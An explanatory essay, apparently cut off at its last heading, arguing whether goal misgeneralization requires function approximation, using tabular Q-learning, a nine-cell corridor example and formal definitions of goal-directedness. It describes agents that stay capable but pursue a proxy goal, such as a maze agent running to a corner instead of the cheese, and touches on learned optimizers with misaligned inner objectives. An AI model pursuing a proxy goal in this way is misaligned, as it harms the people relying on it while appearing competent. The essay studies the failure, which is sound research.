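# Why Goal Misgeneralization Requires Function Approximation Rather Than Tabular Learning

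## Goal misgeneralization, tables and function approximators

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system remains capable in unfamiliar situations but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The simplest way to store what an agent learns is a lookup table with a separate entry for each situation. Most modern systems instead use a function approximator, a formula (often a neural network) that uses the same adjustable numbers for many situations. The storage method affects what the agent does in situations it has never encountered, including whether it can pursue a wrong goal there.

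### A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe the standard model in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent observes the state *s* of its environment and chooses an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* and returns a reward *r*, a single number. A policy maps states to actions, and the agent's task is to find a policy that earns a lot of reward in the long run. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state.

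Suppose the agent is a mouse in a maze. It can step up, down, left or right, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 for everything else. The state consists of everything that affects what happens next, namely the walls, the mouse's square and the cheese's square. Moving the cheese by one square therefore creates a different state, even if the mouse hasn't moved. During training the cheese is always in the top-right corner, but afterwards it can be anywhere.

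Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment with a neural network in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on many different mazes, always with the cheese in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

Which mazes appear, and how often, changes between training and deployment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes this change with two probability distributions over maze layouts, one for training and one for deployment. In the paper, a goal is a reward function. The intended goal rewards reaching the cheese, while a proxy goal, which favours nearly the same behaviour in training, rewards reaching the corner. A layout is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is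 also best for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, so rewards collected there can't discourage running to the corner. A maze with the cheese in the middle distinguishes the two goals. The risk is greatest when training consists almost wholly of non-distinguishing layouts and deployment mostly of distinguishing ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a theorem about this situation. If distinguishing layouts are no more probable in training than the margin of error that training tolerates, some policy counts as near-optimal in training but, in deployment, pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short on the intended goal. Since they assume finitely many layouts and states, a table could represent that policy as well as a network could. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish whether any particular learner would arrive at it. Tables and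 function approximators differ on this point because they learn differently.

### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates a number for each pair of a state and an action: the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and chooses the best actions from then on. In the tabular version each pair has its own entry, Q(s, a). After every step the agent revises one entry by the rule

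Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The reward just received is *r*. The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the largest entry, over all actions *b*, in the row for the new state. It is the current estimate of how well the mouse can do from there, and γ discounts it by one step. The target is r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), and the bracket is the error, which is the target minus the old entry. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that the mouse corrects in each update. After learning, the mouse looks up the row for its current state and takes the action with the largest entry.

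For example, suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all entries start at zero. The mouse starts two squares to the left of the cheese and steps right twice. The first step gives no reward and leads to a state whose entries are all zero, so its entry stays at 0. The second step gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, so its entry rises to 0.5. On the next run through the same maze, the first step leads to a state with an entry of 0.5, so its own entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The second step's entry rises to 0.75. Value therefore spreads backwards from the cheese along the path the mouse has walked.

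Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the update "changes only one entry" and leaves similar states as they were. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, the entries are guaranteed to converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate. A state that never occurs in training does not meet this condition, so the guarantee does not cover it.

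Tables also grow quickly as the number of measurements grows. Bista counts 64 entries for a world of sixteen squares and four actions. A robot with six measurements, each divided into twenty coarse bins, and five actions needs a table with 320 million entries. Most of those entries would go unvisited for a very long time.

### Q-learning with a parameterized function

The usual remedy is to compute the estimates with a function Q(s, a; θ), where θ is a list of adjustable parameters. In the simplest case, linear function approximation, the designer picks some features, which are measured properties of a state and action, and collects them in a list φ(s, a). The estimate is a weighted sum of the features:

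Q(s, a; θ) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

For the mouse, one feature might be 1 when the action brings it closer to the top-right corner and 0 otherwise, and another might do the same for the cheese. Two weights then cover every maze there is. (Whether two such features suffice to solve a maze with dead ends is another matter.)

The learning rule hardly changes. *Momentum Q-learning with Finite-Sample Convergence Guarantee* (2020) gives it for the linear case in a form equivalent to

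θ ← θ + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) ] φ(s, a)

The bracket is the same error as before, but the tabular rule uses it to correct a single entry, while the linear rule uses it to adjust each weight in proportion to that weight's feature. A neural network follows the same pattern, with φ(s, a) replaced by the gradient of Q, which lists how strongly the estimate responds to a small change in each parameter. For a weighted sum, that gradient is φ(s, a). The rule is called "semi-gradient" because it treats the target as fixed, even though the target also depends on θ.

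The mouse uses the same weights in every maze, so a correction in one maze changes its estimates in the others. If a rewarded step raises the weight on "closer to the corner", the estimate rises for every step towards the corner, including in mazes the mouse has never entered.

A table is a special case of this scheme in which every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The sixteen-square world then has 64 features, exactly one of which is on at any time. The weighted sum therefore reduces to a single weight, θ_(s,a), which is the table entry for that pair. Because φ(s, a) is zero everywhere except in the place for (s, a), the learning rule changes θ_(s,a) by α times the error and leaves every other weight unchanged. This is the tabular rule, with θ_(s,a) written in place of Q(s, a).

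The construction is standard. *Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) uses it to extend a result about linear methods to tables, and *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) obtains its tabular algorithm by setting the feature matrix to the identity. A table is therefore technically a function approximator, though a degenerate one. When people contrast the two, they mean the difference between features that belong to only one situation and features that many situations share.

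### Wrong goal, wrong reward, lost skill

A badly written reward is one of two failures that are easy to confuse with goal misgeneralization. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that ran to the corner would earn full reward, and the fault would lie with the designer. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the reward function used in training. The behaviour scores high if the reward was badly written and low if the goal misgeneralized. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the problem to feedback that is correct but incomplete, so that more than one goal fits it.

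The other is a capability failure, in which the agent no longer pursues any goal competently in the new situation. The mouse bumps into walls or walks in circles. Shah and colleagues show both outcomes in one agent. It was rewarded in training for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following an expert bot that knew the order. When they turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot instead. It steered around the obstacles well but collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The distinction matters for safety because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can reach bad outcomes that an incapable agent would reach only by accident.

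The failure can also occur without a neural network, in a model with only three shared features. Shah and colleagues also describe a flight-booking assistant with one weight each for cost, number of stops and night travel. It looks for weights that reproduce a customer's past choices. Many settings do, including one that favours expensive night flights. With that setting, the assistant then books the worst available flight for a customer who wants cheap daytime ones.

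All of this depends on terms like "skilled" and "directed at", which are harder to define than they seem. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether pursuit of some goal explains an agent's path better than a fixed routine does.

### Where the idea came from

Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the problem back to at least 2016. The fullest early treatment is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which describes an imagined agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. When the agent is placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to the doors or, just as reliably, to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, its capabilities have generalized but its objective has not.

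*Risks from Learned Optimization* is mainly about a narrower subject than goal misgeneralization. It discusses learned systems that search internally for options that score well by an objective represented inside the system. It calls the problem of matching that objective to the training objective *inner* alignment, and the problem of specifying the right training objective *outer* alignment.

The 2022 papers dropped the requirement of internal search. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations, in mazes and in video games such as CoinRun. An earlier version of their paper used the term "objective robustness failure"; they took the present name from Shah and colleagues, and they credit Rohin Shah with proposing it. Both groups require only that the agent behave *as if* it pursued the wrong goal. This behavioural definition leaves open whether a lookup table can misgeneralize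 its goal, whereas a definition based on internal search would nearly rule that out from the start, because a table does almost no search beyond picking the largest of a few entries.

The behaviour can be surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 neural-network agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, one object at a time. They then offered the agents two objects at once, in 276 pairings. Training had not specified which object the agents should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairings. At least in these mazes, the networks had something like a ranking of goals that carried over to situations they had never seen.

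### Two readings of "requires"

The thesis is that goal misgeneralization requires function approximation. A tabular learner learns nothing about states it never visited, so it has not learned to pursue a wrong goal competently there. A function approximator applies what it learned to new states, where a proxy that matched the intended goal in training can diverge from it.

How far this is true depends on what "requires" means. The strict reading is that an agent that keeps its values or its policy in a table can never misgeneralize its goal. On a looser reading, learning in one situation must change what the agent does in another, but this can happen anywhere in the agent. The two readings differ for an agent that has a table but shares learning between situations elsewhere, for instance in the step that decides which situations are assigned to the same row.

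## What a lookup table does in states it never visited

A tabular Q-learner's table has a row for each state, including those it never visited, with a number for each action. In an unvisited state, the agent still takes the action with the largest number, but the programmer set those numbers before training and training has not changed them.

### One update, one entry

Q-learning revises the entry for the action the agent has just taken. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) also states explicitly what is usually left implicit, that the update leaves every other entry unchanged. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, call the learned values of different states "decoupled" in a table. With function approximation, improving the estimate for one state generally makes the estimates for others worse.

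Some tabular methods change many entries at once. Kaelbling and colleagues describe one, TD(λ), which gives each state an "eligibility" that is high just after a visit and then fades. It applies each correction to all states in proportion to their eligibility. A state the agent has never visited has an eligibility of zero, so its entry still does not change.

### How far value travels

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the estimates for different states in a table do not influence each other. This is true in that each update changes only one state's row, but the update also reads the next state's row. That is how value spread backwards from the cheese in the mouse's maze, and it can spread only along steps the agent has made.

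Sutton and Barto show how slow this can be with a tabular Q-learner in a small maze, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and all table entries start at zero. In its first run, the agent took about 1,700 steps and learned only the last step into the goal. Each later run added about one more step to the learned route, and the agent needed around 25 runs to find a near-optimal path. A second agent, Dyna-Q, which also stored the transitions it had experienced and replayed 50 of them between real steps, needed three runs. However, Dyna-Q replays only state-action pairs that it has already tried, so replay spreads value faster within the visited region but not beyond it.

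*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that a tabular Q-learner trained by repeatedly sampling from a fixed set of recorded steps converges to the optimal values for a modified environment. In that environment, each action recorded in a state leads to its observed next states with the same frequencies as in the recording. Any action not recorded for that state ends the episode, with a reward equal to the initial value of its table entry.

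Starting values can therefore spread into visited states and mislead the agent about them, but learned values can't spread to unvisited states, because value moves only backwards along recorded steps and no recorded step leads from an unvisited state. For example, if the starting value is 5, γ is 0.9, and no move left was ever recorded from some square, then stepping into that square comes to look worth at least 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the agent heads there.

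### A corridor of nine cells

A corridor of nine cells is an example small enough to check by hand. The cells are numbered 1 to 9 from left to right, and one of them holds a coin. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. The state is the pair (agent cell, coin cell). There are 9 × 8 = 72 states in which the agent and coin are in different cells, and with two actions per state, the table has 144 entries for them.

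In training the coin is always at cell 9, and the agent starts each run in a random cell from 1 to 8. It therefore visits only 8 of the 72 states and changes at most 16 of the 144 entries. With γ at 0.9 and enough training, the entry for stepping right approaches 1 at cell 8, 0.9 at cell 7, and so on down to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, at cell 1. In all eight states, "right" has the larger entry.

Now put the coin at cell 1 and the agent at cell 5. These are the rows around the agent, with all entries having started at zero:

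| Agent's cell | Coin at 9: left | Coin at 9: right | Coin at 1: left | Coin at 1: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The agent reads the two columns on the right. The numbers for the same cells with the coin at 9 are elsewhere in the table, and the agent doesn't use them. The coin stays at cell 1 for the whole run, so the agent never reaches a state it visited in training, and training never updated any of the entries it reads.

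If the agent breaks ties at random, it is equally likely to move left or right at each step. It has a (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 chance of moving right four times in a row, to where the coin used to be, and the same chance of moving left four times in a row, to where the coin is now. On average it needs 52 steps to reach a coin four steps away. Letting it keep learning during the test would not help at first, because until it finds the coin, every reward and every entry it reads is 0, so every error is 0.

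A single run could still mislead an observer, because cell 5 is in the middle and half of these random walks reach cell 9 before cell 1. But the agent doesn't go there directly or stay once it arrives. Langosco and colleagues describe a very similar capability failure in a grid world, where a policy has memorized the path from start to goal and acts randomly elsewhere. A neural network can behave differently in a similar test. In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020), a deep Q-learner trained with a single goal cell still headed for that cell after the goal had moved, and a corridor agent with shared features can do the same.

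### What the convergence theorem covers

The convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning has an exact form. Take one state-action pair, and let α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on be the learning rates on successive visits to it. The guarantee requires

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

for every pair. A learning rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both conditions: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 2. Sutton and Barto explain that the first condition keeps the steps large enough to overcome the starting values and any bad luck, and the second makes them small enough for the estimates to settle.

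*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the first condition already requires the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. No learning rate exceeds 1, so finitely many of them can't add up to infinity. A pair the agent never tries has no learning rates to add, so it fails the condition.

With a constant learning rate α, a table entry after n updates is a weighted average of its targets and its starting value, and the starting value has weight (1 − α)ⁿ. If α is 0.5, that weight is 1/2 after one update, 1/16 after four and less than 1/1000 after ten. With no updates the weight is 1, so the entry for a state that was never visited still holds its starting value.

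*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), which formalizes a convergence proof for Q-learning, states the requirement as an assumption that the agent's behaviour can eventually take it from any state-action pair to any other. The corridor as a whole doesn't meet this assumption, because nothing the agent does in training moves the coin. The eight training states form a smaller environment that does meet it, if the agent explores enough and a new run begins whenever one ends. In that environment, the table converges to the correct values for the reward it trained on.

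So a table learns the intended behaviour in states where it has enough experience, and learns nothing about states it never visited. Training in the corridor is as ambiguous for a table as for a network, because a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching cell 9 would produce the same 16 numbers. But the agent uses those numbers only in states where the two goals agree.

"Enough experience" can mean a great many samples. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) gives an example with only six states and γ at 0.8, in which the output of standard Q-learning is still useless after a million samples. Covering every state also takes a lot of training. Adding runs with the coin at cell 1 would teach the agent about eight more states but nothing about a coin at cell 2. To learn the whole corridor, it needs training runs with the coin in each of the nine cells.

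### Random ties, fixed ties and optimism

A random walk is only one way to act on a row of equal numbers. Sutton and Barto say only that the agent should break ties "in some arbitrary way, perhaps randomly". The tie-breaking rule hardly matters in states where the agent has learned a lot, but in unvisited states it can determine everything the agent does.

Some designers make the random default explicit. In one experiment in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent looks up its recent history in a dictionary built on a small grid, and then faces much larger grids. When it finds no matching entry, it picks an action uniformly at random. A table that stores a policy instead of values can also default to random actions. Sutton and Barto describe a learner that keeps a numerical preference for each action and turns the preferences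 into probabilities. The preferences all start equal, so a learner with a separate set for each state would choose at random in any state it had never visited.

The agent's behavior looks more deliberate under a fixed tie rule. Many programs break ties by taking the first action on the list. If that action is "left", the agent at cell 5 with the coin at cell 1 walks straight to the coin in four steps, the best possible route. Anyone who tested only that case might conclude that the table had generalized to the new position. Of the corridor's 64 unvisited states, the rule succeeds in the 36 where the coin is to the agent's left. In the other 28, the agent walks to cell 1 and keeps stepping into the wall.

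The tie rule "right" is more troubling because it can make the agent look as if it had learned the wrong goal. The agent picks up the coin if the coin is on its way (28 states), and otherwise walks directly to cell 9 and stays there (36 states). A goal-misgeneralizing agent that had learned to reach the right-hand end would take the same path. Since the agent did learn to go right in training, an observer who saw only its path couldn't tell the tie rule from a learned goal. The rule "left" could not pass for a proxy goal, because it doesn't match the training behaviour.

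Optimistic starting values can make the agent's behavior look even more purposeful. The programmer fills the table with numbers at least as high as any return the agent could earn, and the agent goes on learning as it acts. Each time an action turns out worse than its entry, the entry falls, so the agent turns to the actions it has tried least. Suppose every entry in the corridor starts at 1, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. From cell 5 the agent steps right and finds no coin, so that entry drops to 0.95. When it next returns to cell 5, the entry for "left" is still 1, so the agent goes left.

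Assuming that every untried action leads straight to the goal can be a very effective way to explore. In their survey, Kaelbling and colleagues cite Whitehead's example of an environment in which random exploration needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to reach the goal for the first time, where n grows with the size of the environment. An agent that makes this assumption needs on the order of n². For n = 20, that is 400 steps instead of roughly a million, ignoring constant factors. The survey also compares three tabular methods on a grid of 3,277 states, and all three treated every unvisited state as a goal state by default. An observer could fairly describe such an agent as seeking out new places.

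Optimism works only while the agent keeps learning. If the programmer switches learning off before the test, all the entries for a coin at cell 1 stay at the same high number, and the agent goes back to using its tie rule. Optimism also doesn't distinguish between unvisited states. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) discusses agents that earn a bonus for entering rarely visited states. Without generalization, every unvisited state receives the same bonus, even one that closely resembles a state the agent knows well.

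### Changing the reward

We can test whether any of these behaviours is a learned goal by training the agent again with a different reward. If the coin stays at cell 9 in training but the agent is now rewarded for reaching cell 1, it learns to walk left instead of right in the states it trains on. When we then put the coin at cell 1 and the agent at cell 5, the agent still walks to cell 9 under the tie rule "right", as it did before. Rewarding it for standing still in cell 4, or penalising it for touching the coin, would make no difference either.

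Let *s* be a state the agent never visits in training. Each update changes only an entry for a state the agent has visited, so the row for *s* keeps its starting values. The agent's choice in *s* depends only on that row and the tie rule, and the training reward affects neither. Two agents that start with the same table and tie rule and never visit *s* will therefore make the same choice in *s*, even if they were trained on different rewards.

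That last condition matters because the states an agent visits during training can depend on the reward, as they might in an open maze. This can't happen in the corridor, because the agent can't move the coin under any reward.

The optimistic case is slightly more complicated because the agent is still learning during the test. It learns from test rewards and from the entries for other states with the coin at cell 1, which all started at the value the programmer chose, so its updates use nothing from training. If the agent finds the coin, the new reward starts to shape its behaviour, but this is ordinary learning in a new situation, and it moves the agent towards the reward it is actually receiving.

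The programmer usually knows something about the reward when choosing the starting values. For example, a value of 1 is optimistic only if returns don't go above 1. Sutton and Barto recommend starting values as an easy way to supply such prior knowledge. The programmer could also give "right" a slightly higher starting value than "left" in every row. An agent using that table would run skilfully to cell 9 in every new state where the coin wasn't in the way, which is the sort of policy whose existence Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove. But the programmer would have put the wrong goal in the table before the agent received any reward.

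In other environments an agent can move by chance from an unvisited state into one it visited during training, and from then on it acts on what it learned. This doesn't let a table pursue a proxy either. If the state includes everything that affects the next state and the reward, the best action in a familiar state is the same after training as it was during training, and the table has learned that action.

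The argument depends on the state including the coin's position. If the designer left it out, the agent at cell 5 would use the same row wherever the coin was, and training with the coin at cell 9 would already have filled in that row.

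## What counts as skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

A corridor agent that walks to cell 9 because it breaks ties by moving right takes the same path as a neural network that has learned to go there. Deciding whether either is skilfully pursuing a wrong goal requires a definition of skilled pursuit. Langosco and colleagues adapted theirs from earlier work on when it makes sense to attribute a goal to something.

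### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain the same object by describing its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever serves its desires. For a falling stone, the mechanical description is more useful, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without searching ahead, the agent description is more useful. "It wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, whereas a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

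Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the reward function it optimizes. An observer watches a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and moves, and works out how probable it would be if it came from an agent, p_agt(τ), and if it came from a device, p_dev(τ). If the observer considers the two equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

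P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / [ p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ) ]

The experiment used a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. A device chose each move from a table, based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, the table had 24 rows. The calculation classified an object that ran in circles as a device, and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away also counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. An object that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although an observer might say it wanted to avoid walls.

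### The definition of Langosco and colleagues

Langosco and colleagues write the two probabilities as weighted averages:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R, and η_agt(R) is the weight the observer gives each one before seeing anything. The second does the same for devices d. The observer finds p_dev(τ | d) by running the device in the environment to see how often it would produce τ. Finding p_agt(τ | R) requires a model of how something pursuing R would behave. In their gridworld, Langosco and colleagues assume that it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and errs otherwise, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so something that makes mistakes can still count as an agent.

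On this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The observer can then infer which goal the policy pursues, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

The corridor is small enough that we can do the sum by hand. The possible goals are "spend as much time as possible in cell k", for k from 1 to 9, each with weight 1/9. A device chooses each move based on its last move and whether it faces an empty cell, a wall or the coin. Its table therefore has six rows, with two possible moves in each, which gives 64 possible devices. We weight these equally and assume, for simplicity, that neither agents nor devices make mistakes.

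With the coin now at cell 1, the agent starts at cell 5 facing right, walks to cell 9 and keeps stepping into the wall. Only one of the nine goals, "cell 9", would produce this behavior, so p_agt is 1/9. A quarter of the 64 devices would also produce it, because they keep going right whether they face an empty cell or a wall, so p_dev is 1/4. The probability that the corridor walker is an agent is therefore 4/13, or about 0.31.

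With these devices, breaking ties by moving right does not produce goal misgeneralization, and neither does a neural network that walks the same path. A straight walk is not evidence of a goal, because the rule "keep going" is enough to explain it. Environments such as mazes give better evidence, because reaching a goal there takes different moves in places that look alike from close up.

### Four kinds of path on a 20 × 20 grid

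Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted the paths to imitate four kinds of behaviour, without training anything, so that they knew the right answer in advance.

The paths used one fixed start cell and one fixed goal cell, plus a random start and a random goal drawn for each path. In the in-distribution case, the goal stayed in its fixed cell and the path was the shortest one to it from the random start. For goal misgeneralization, the goal moved to the random cell, but the path was still the shortest one to the fixed goal cell. For robust behaviour, the path was the shortest one to wherever the goal was. For the capability failure, the goal stayed in its fixed cell and the path moved in random directions for 50 steps from the random start. If this walk ever met the shortest path between the fixed start and the fixed goal, it followed that path to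 the goal.

The possible goals were all the accessible cells, plus the goal's actual position. The devices were tables that responded to the kind of cell they faced: empty, wall, start or goal. In the results below, smaller numbers in the middle columns mean better explanations.

| Type of path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
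| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing paths, the gap of 15.9 corresponds to odds of about eight million to one in favour of an agent. The gap is much smaller for the capability failure. Guessing each of 50 moves at random from four directions would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3, so the devices explain these walks no better than guessing does, and the agents do slightly worse. The probability of 0.0674 therefore means that no goal explains the walks, not that some device explains them well. Orseau and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved an object at random for 100 steps. Its probability of being an agent was 0.08, though the devices hardly explained its path either.

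The test shows that the definition classifies these paths correctly, but not that any learner would produce them. The evidence that learners do comes from experiments with trained networks, such as the mouse that ran to the corner. Langosco and colleagues did not compute the two probabilities in that work. They proposed a goal that fitted the agent's behavior, and they acknowledge that in large environments the calculation is intractable and a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

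### The capability failure as a table learner

Although no tabular learner took part, the scripted capability failure is a good description of a tabular Q-learner that has learned the shortest path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. If it starts somewhere else and breaks ties at random, it wanders until it happens to meet that path, then follows it to the goal.

Unlike the simplified learner in the script, a real Q-learner explores while it trains, so it would also learn about cells near the path and find its way home sooner. If it explored the whole grid, moving its start would cause no failure.

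Moving the goal has a larger effect than moving the start. A moved goal makes even the states on the old path new, as in the corridor, unless the table records only the agent's position.

### Could it have reached the intended goal?

Shah and colleagues also require the model to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. By their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. If the model isn't capable of the intended goal, they call the result a capability failure.

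The flight-booking assistant meets this condition easily. The customer's true weights for cost, stops and night travel are −1, −5 and −3, and the assistant has learned 1, −5 and 2. Correcting its weights for cost and night travel would make it book the right flights everywhere. But it could not learn to choose the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because none of its three features measures that.

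In the corridor, a trained table fails the condition. When the coin moves to cell 1, the 16 entries for that coin position are all zero, as they are in an untrained table. If we tune both tables with the same tie rule and the same random choices, these entries will stay identical throughout. Training with the coin at cell 9 therefore doesn't reduce the tuning needed, so the trained table isn't capable of reaching the coin at cell 1 in the sense of Shah and colleagues. This is true even under the tie rule "right", which takes the agent efficiently to cell 9.

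Typing the correct entries into a table could be called tuning, but it differs from changing the assistant's weights because we would have to know the right action in every state, and so would be writing the policy ourselves. Shah and colleagues call what counts as quick tuning a "thorny question" and describe their definition of capability as provisional.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition that leaves out tuning. It requires the system to behave optimally for the intended goal in training. In the new situations, the system must behave optimally for some other goal and very badly for the intended one. The corridor table with the tie rule "right" meets both requirements when the coin moves to cell 1. It always fetches the coin in training, and afterwards it acts optimally for the goal of being at cell 9 and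 never fetches the coin. If ties are broken at random, the table fails the second requirement, unless we count trivial goals under which every action is equally good.

So the tie rule "right" produces goal misgeneralization according to Friedl and colleagues, but not according to Shah and colleagues. Friedl and colleagues look only at what the system does in the two settings, while Shah and colleagues also consider how easily it could learn to do something else, which depends on how it learns.

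### How much depends on the observer

These disagreements are partly inherent in the subject. In one of the trajectories that Orseau and colleagues tested, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the observer allowed for agents that switch goals, the agent explanation scored 30.3 and the device explanation 64.5 (lower is better). When every agent had to keep a single goal, the agent explanation's score rose to 92.1, making the device explanation the better one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

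The two kinds of failure are also hard to tell apart in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal may lead to a loss of capability, and some authors use the term "goal misgeneralization" loosely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of goal misgeneralization in which a decision-tree policy has to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the goal or the lava moves, the agent "gets stuck". That could be goal misgeneralization if the agent first steers to where the goal used to be. If it just stops making progress, the failure is closer to what Shah and colleagues call a capability failure.

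### Does the definition settle the matter in advance?

An obvious objection to using Langosco and colleagues' definition here is that it seems to make the thesis empty. They define goal misgeneralization as behaving more like an agent than a device, and in their gridworld test they define a device as a tabular policy. Tables would then be unable to misgeneralize by definition.

However, the devices are very restricted tables, whose response depends only on the cell in front of them and not on their position. A table learner on the same grid would have a row for each combination of its own position and the goal's, up to 400 × 400 = 160,000 rows. Such a table can easily hold the shortest path from every cell to a fixed corner. The calculation would classify it as an agent, because the only input is the path, regardless of what produced it.

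Even if every table over positions counted as a device, the agent explanation could still win. Some table would match any path whose move depends only on position, but the observer has to spread the prior over all the tables. If they are equally likely, a particular path through n different cells has a probability of (1/4)ⁿ. If an agent makes no mistakes and has one of 400 equally likely goals, its path has a probability of at least 1/400 when there is only one shortest route. Since 4⁵ is 1,024, the agent explanation wins after five moves. If two moves are equally good at every step and the agent chooses between them at random, it wins after nine.

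The same change reverses the result for the corridor. With the coin fixed at cell 1, a table over positions has to choose "right" in all five cells from 5 to 9, and one table in 32 does. The probability that the walker is an agent rises from 0.31 to 0.78. The result therefore depends heavily on which devices are included, but including more tables made this table look more like an agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does without devices, and measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. It models the system as pursuing the goal noisily, at whichever level of competence best predicts the actions. The score is the average log probability of the actions under this model, minus their log probability under a uniformly random policy. For example, a mouse that must go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80%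 of the time, scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniformly random policy scores 0 for every goal. A table with random ties therefore shows no goal-directedness in unvisited states, and this conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's definition of a device. Under the tie rule "right", the corridor table gets the maximum score for the goal of being at cell 9. (The goal has to concern outcomes such as the agent's position. Any deterministic policy is perfectly directed at taking the actions it takes, which tells us nothing.)

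### Storing a policy and learning one

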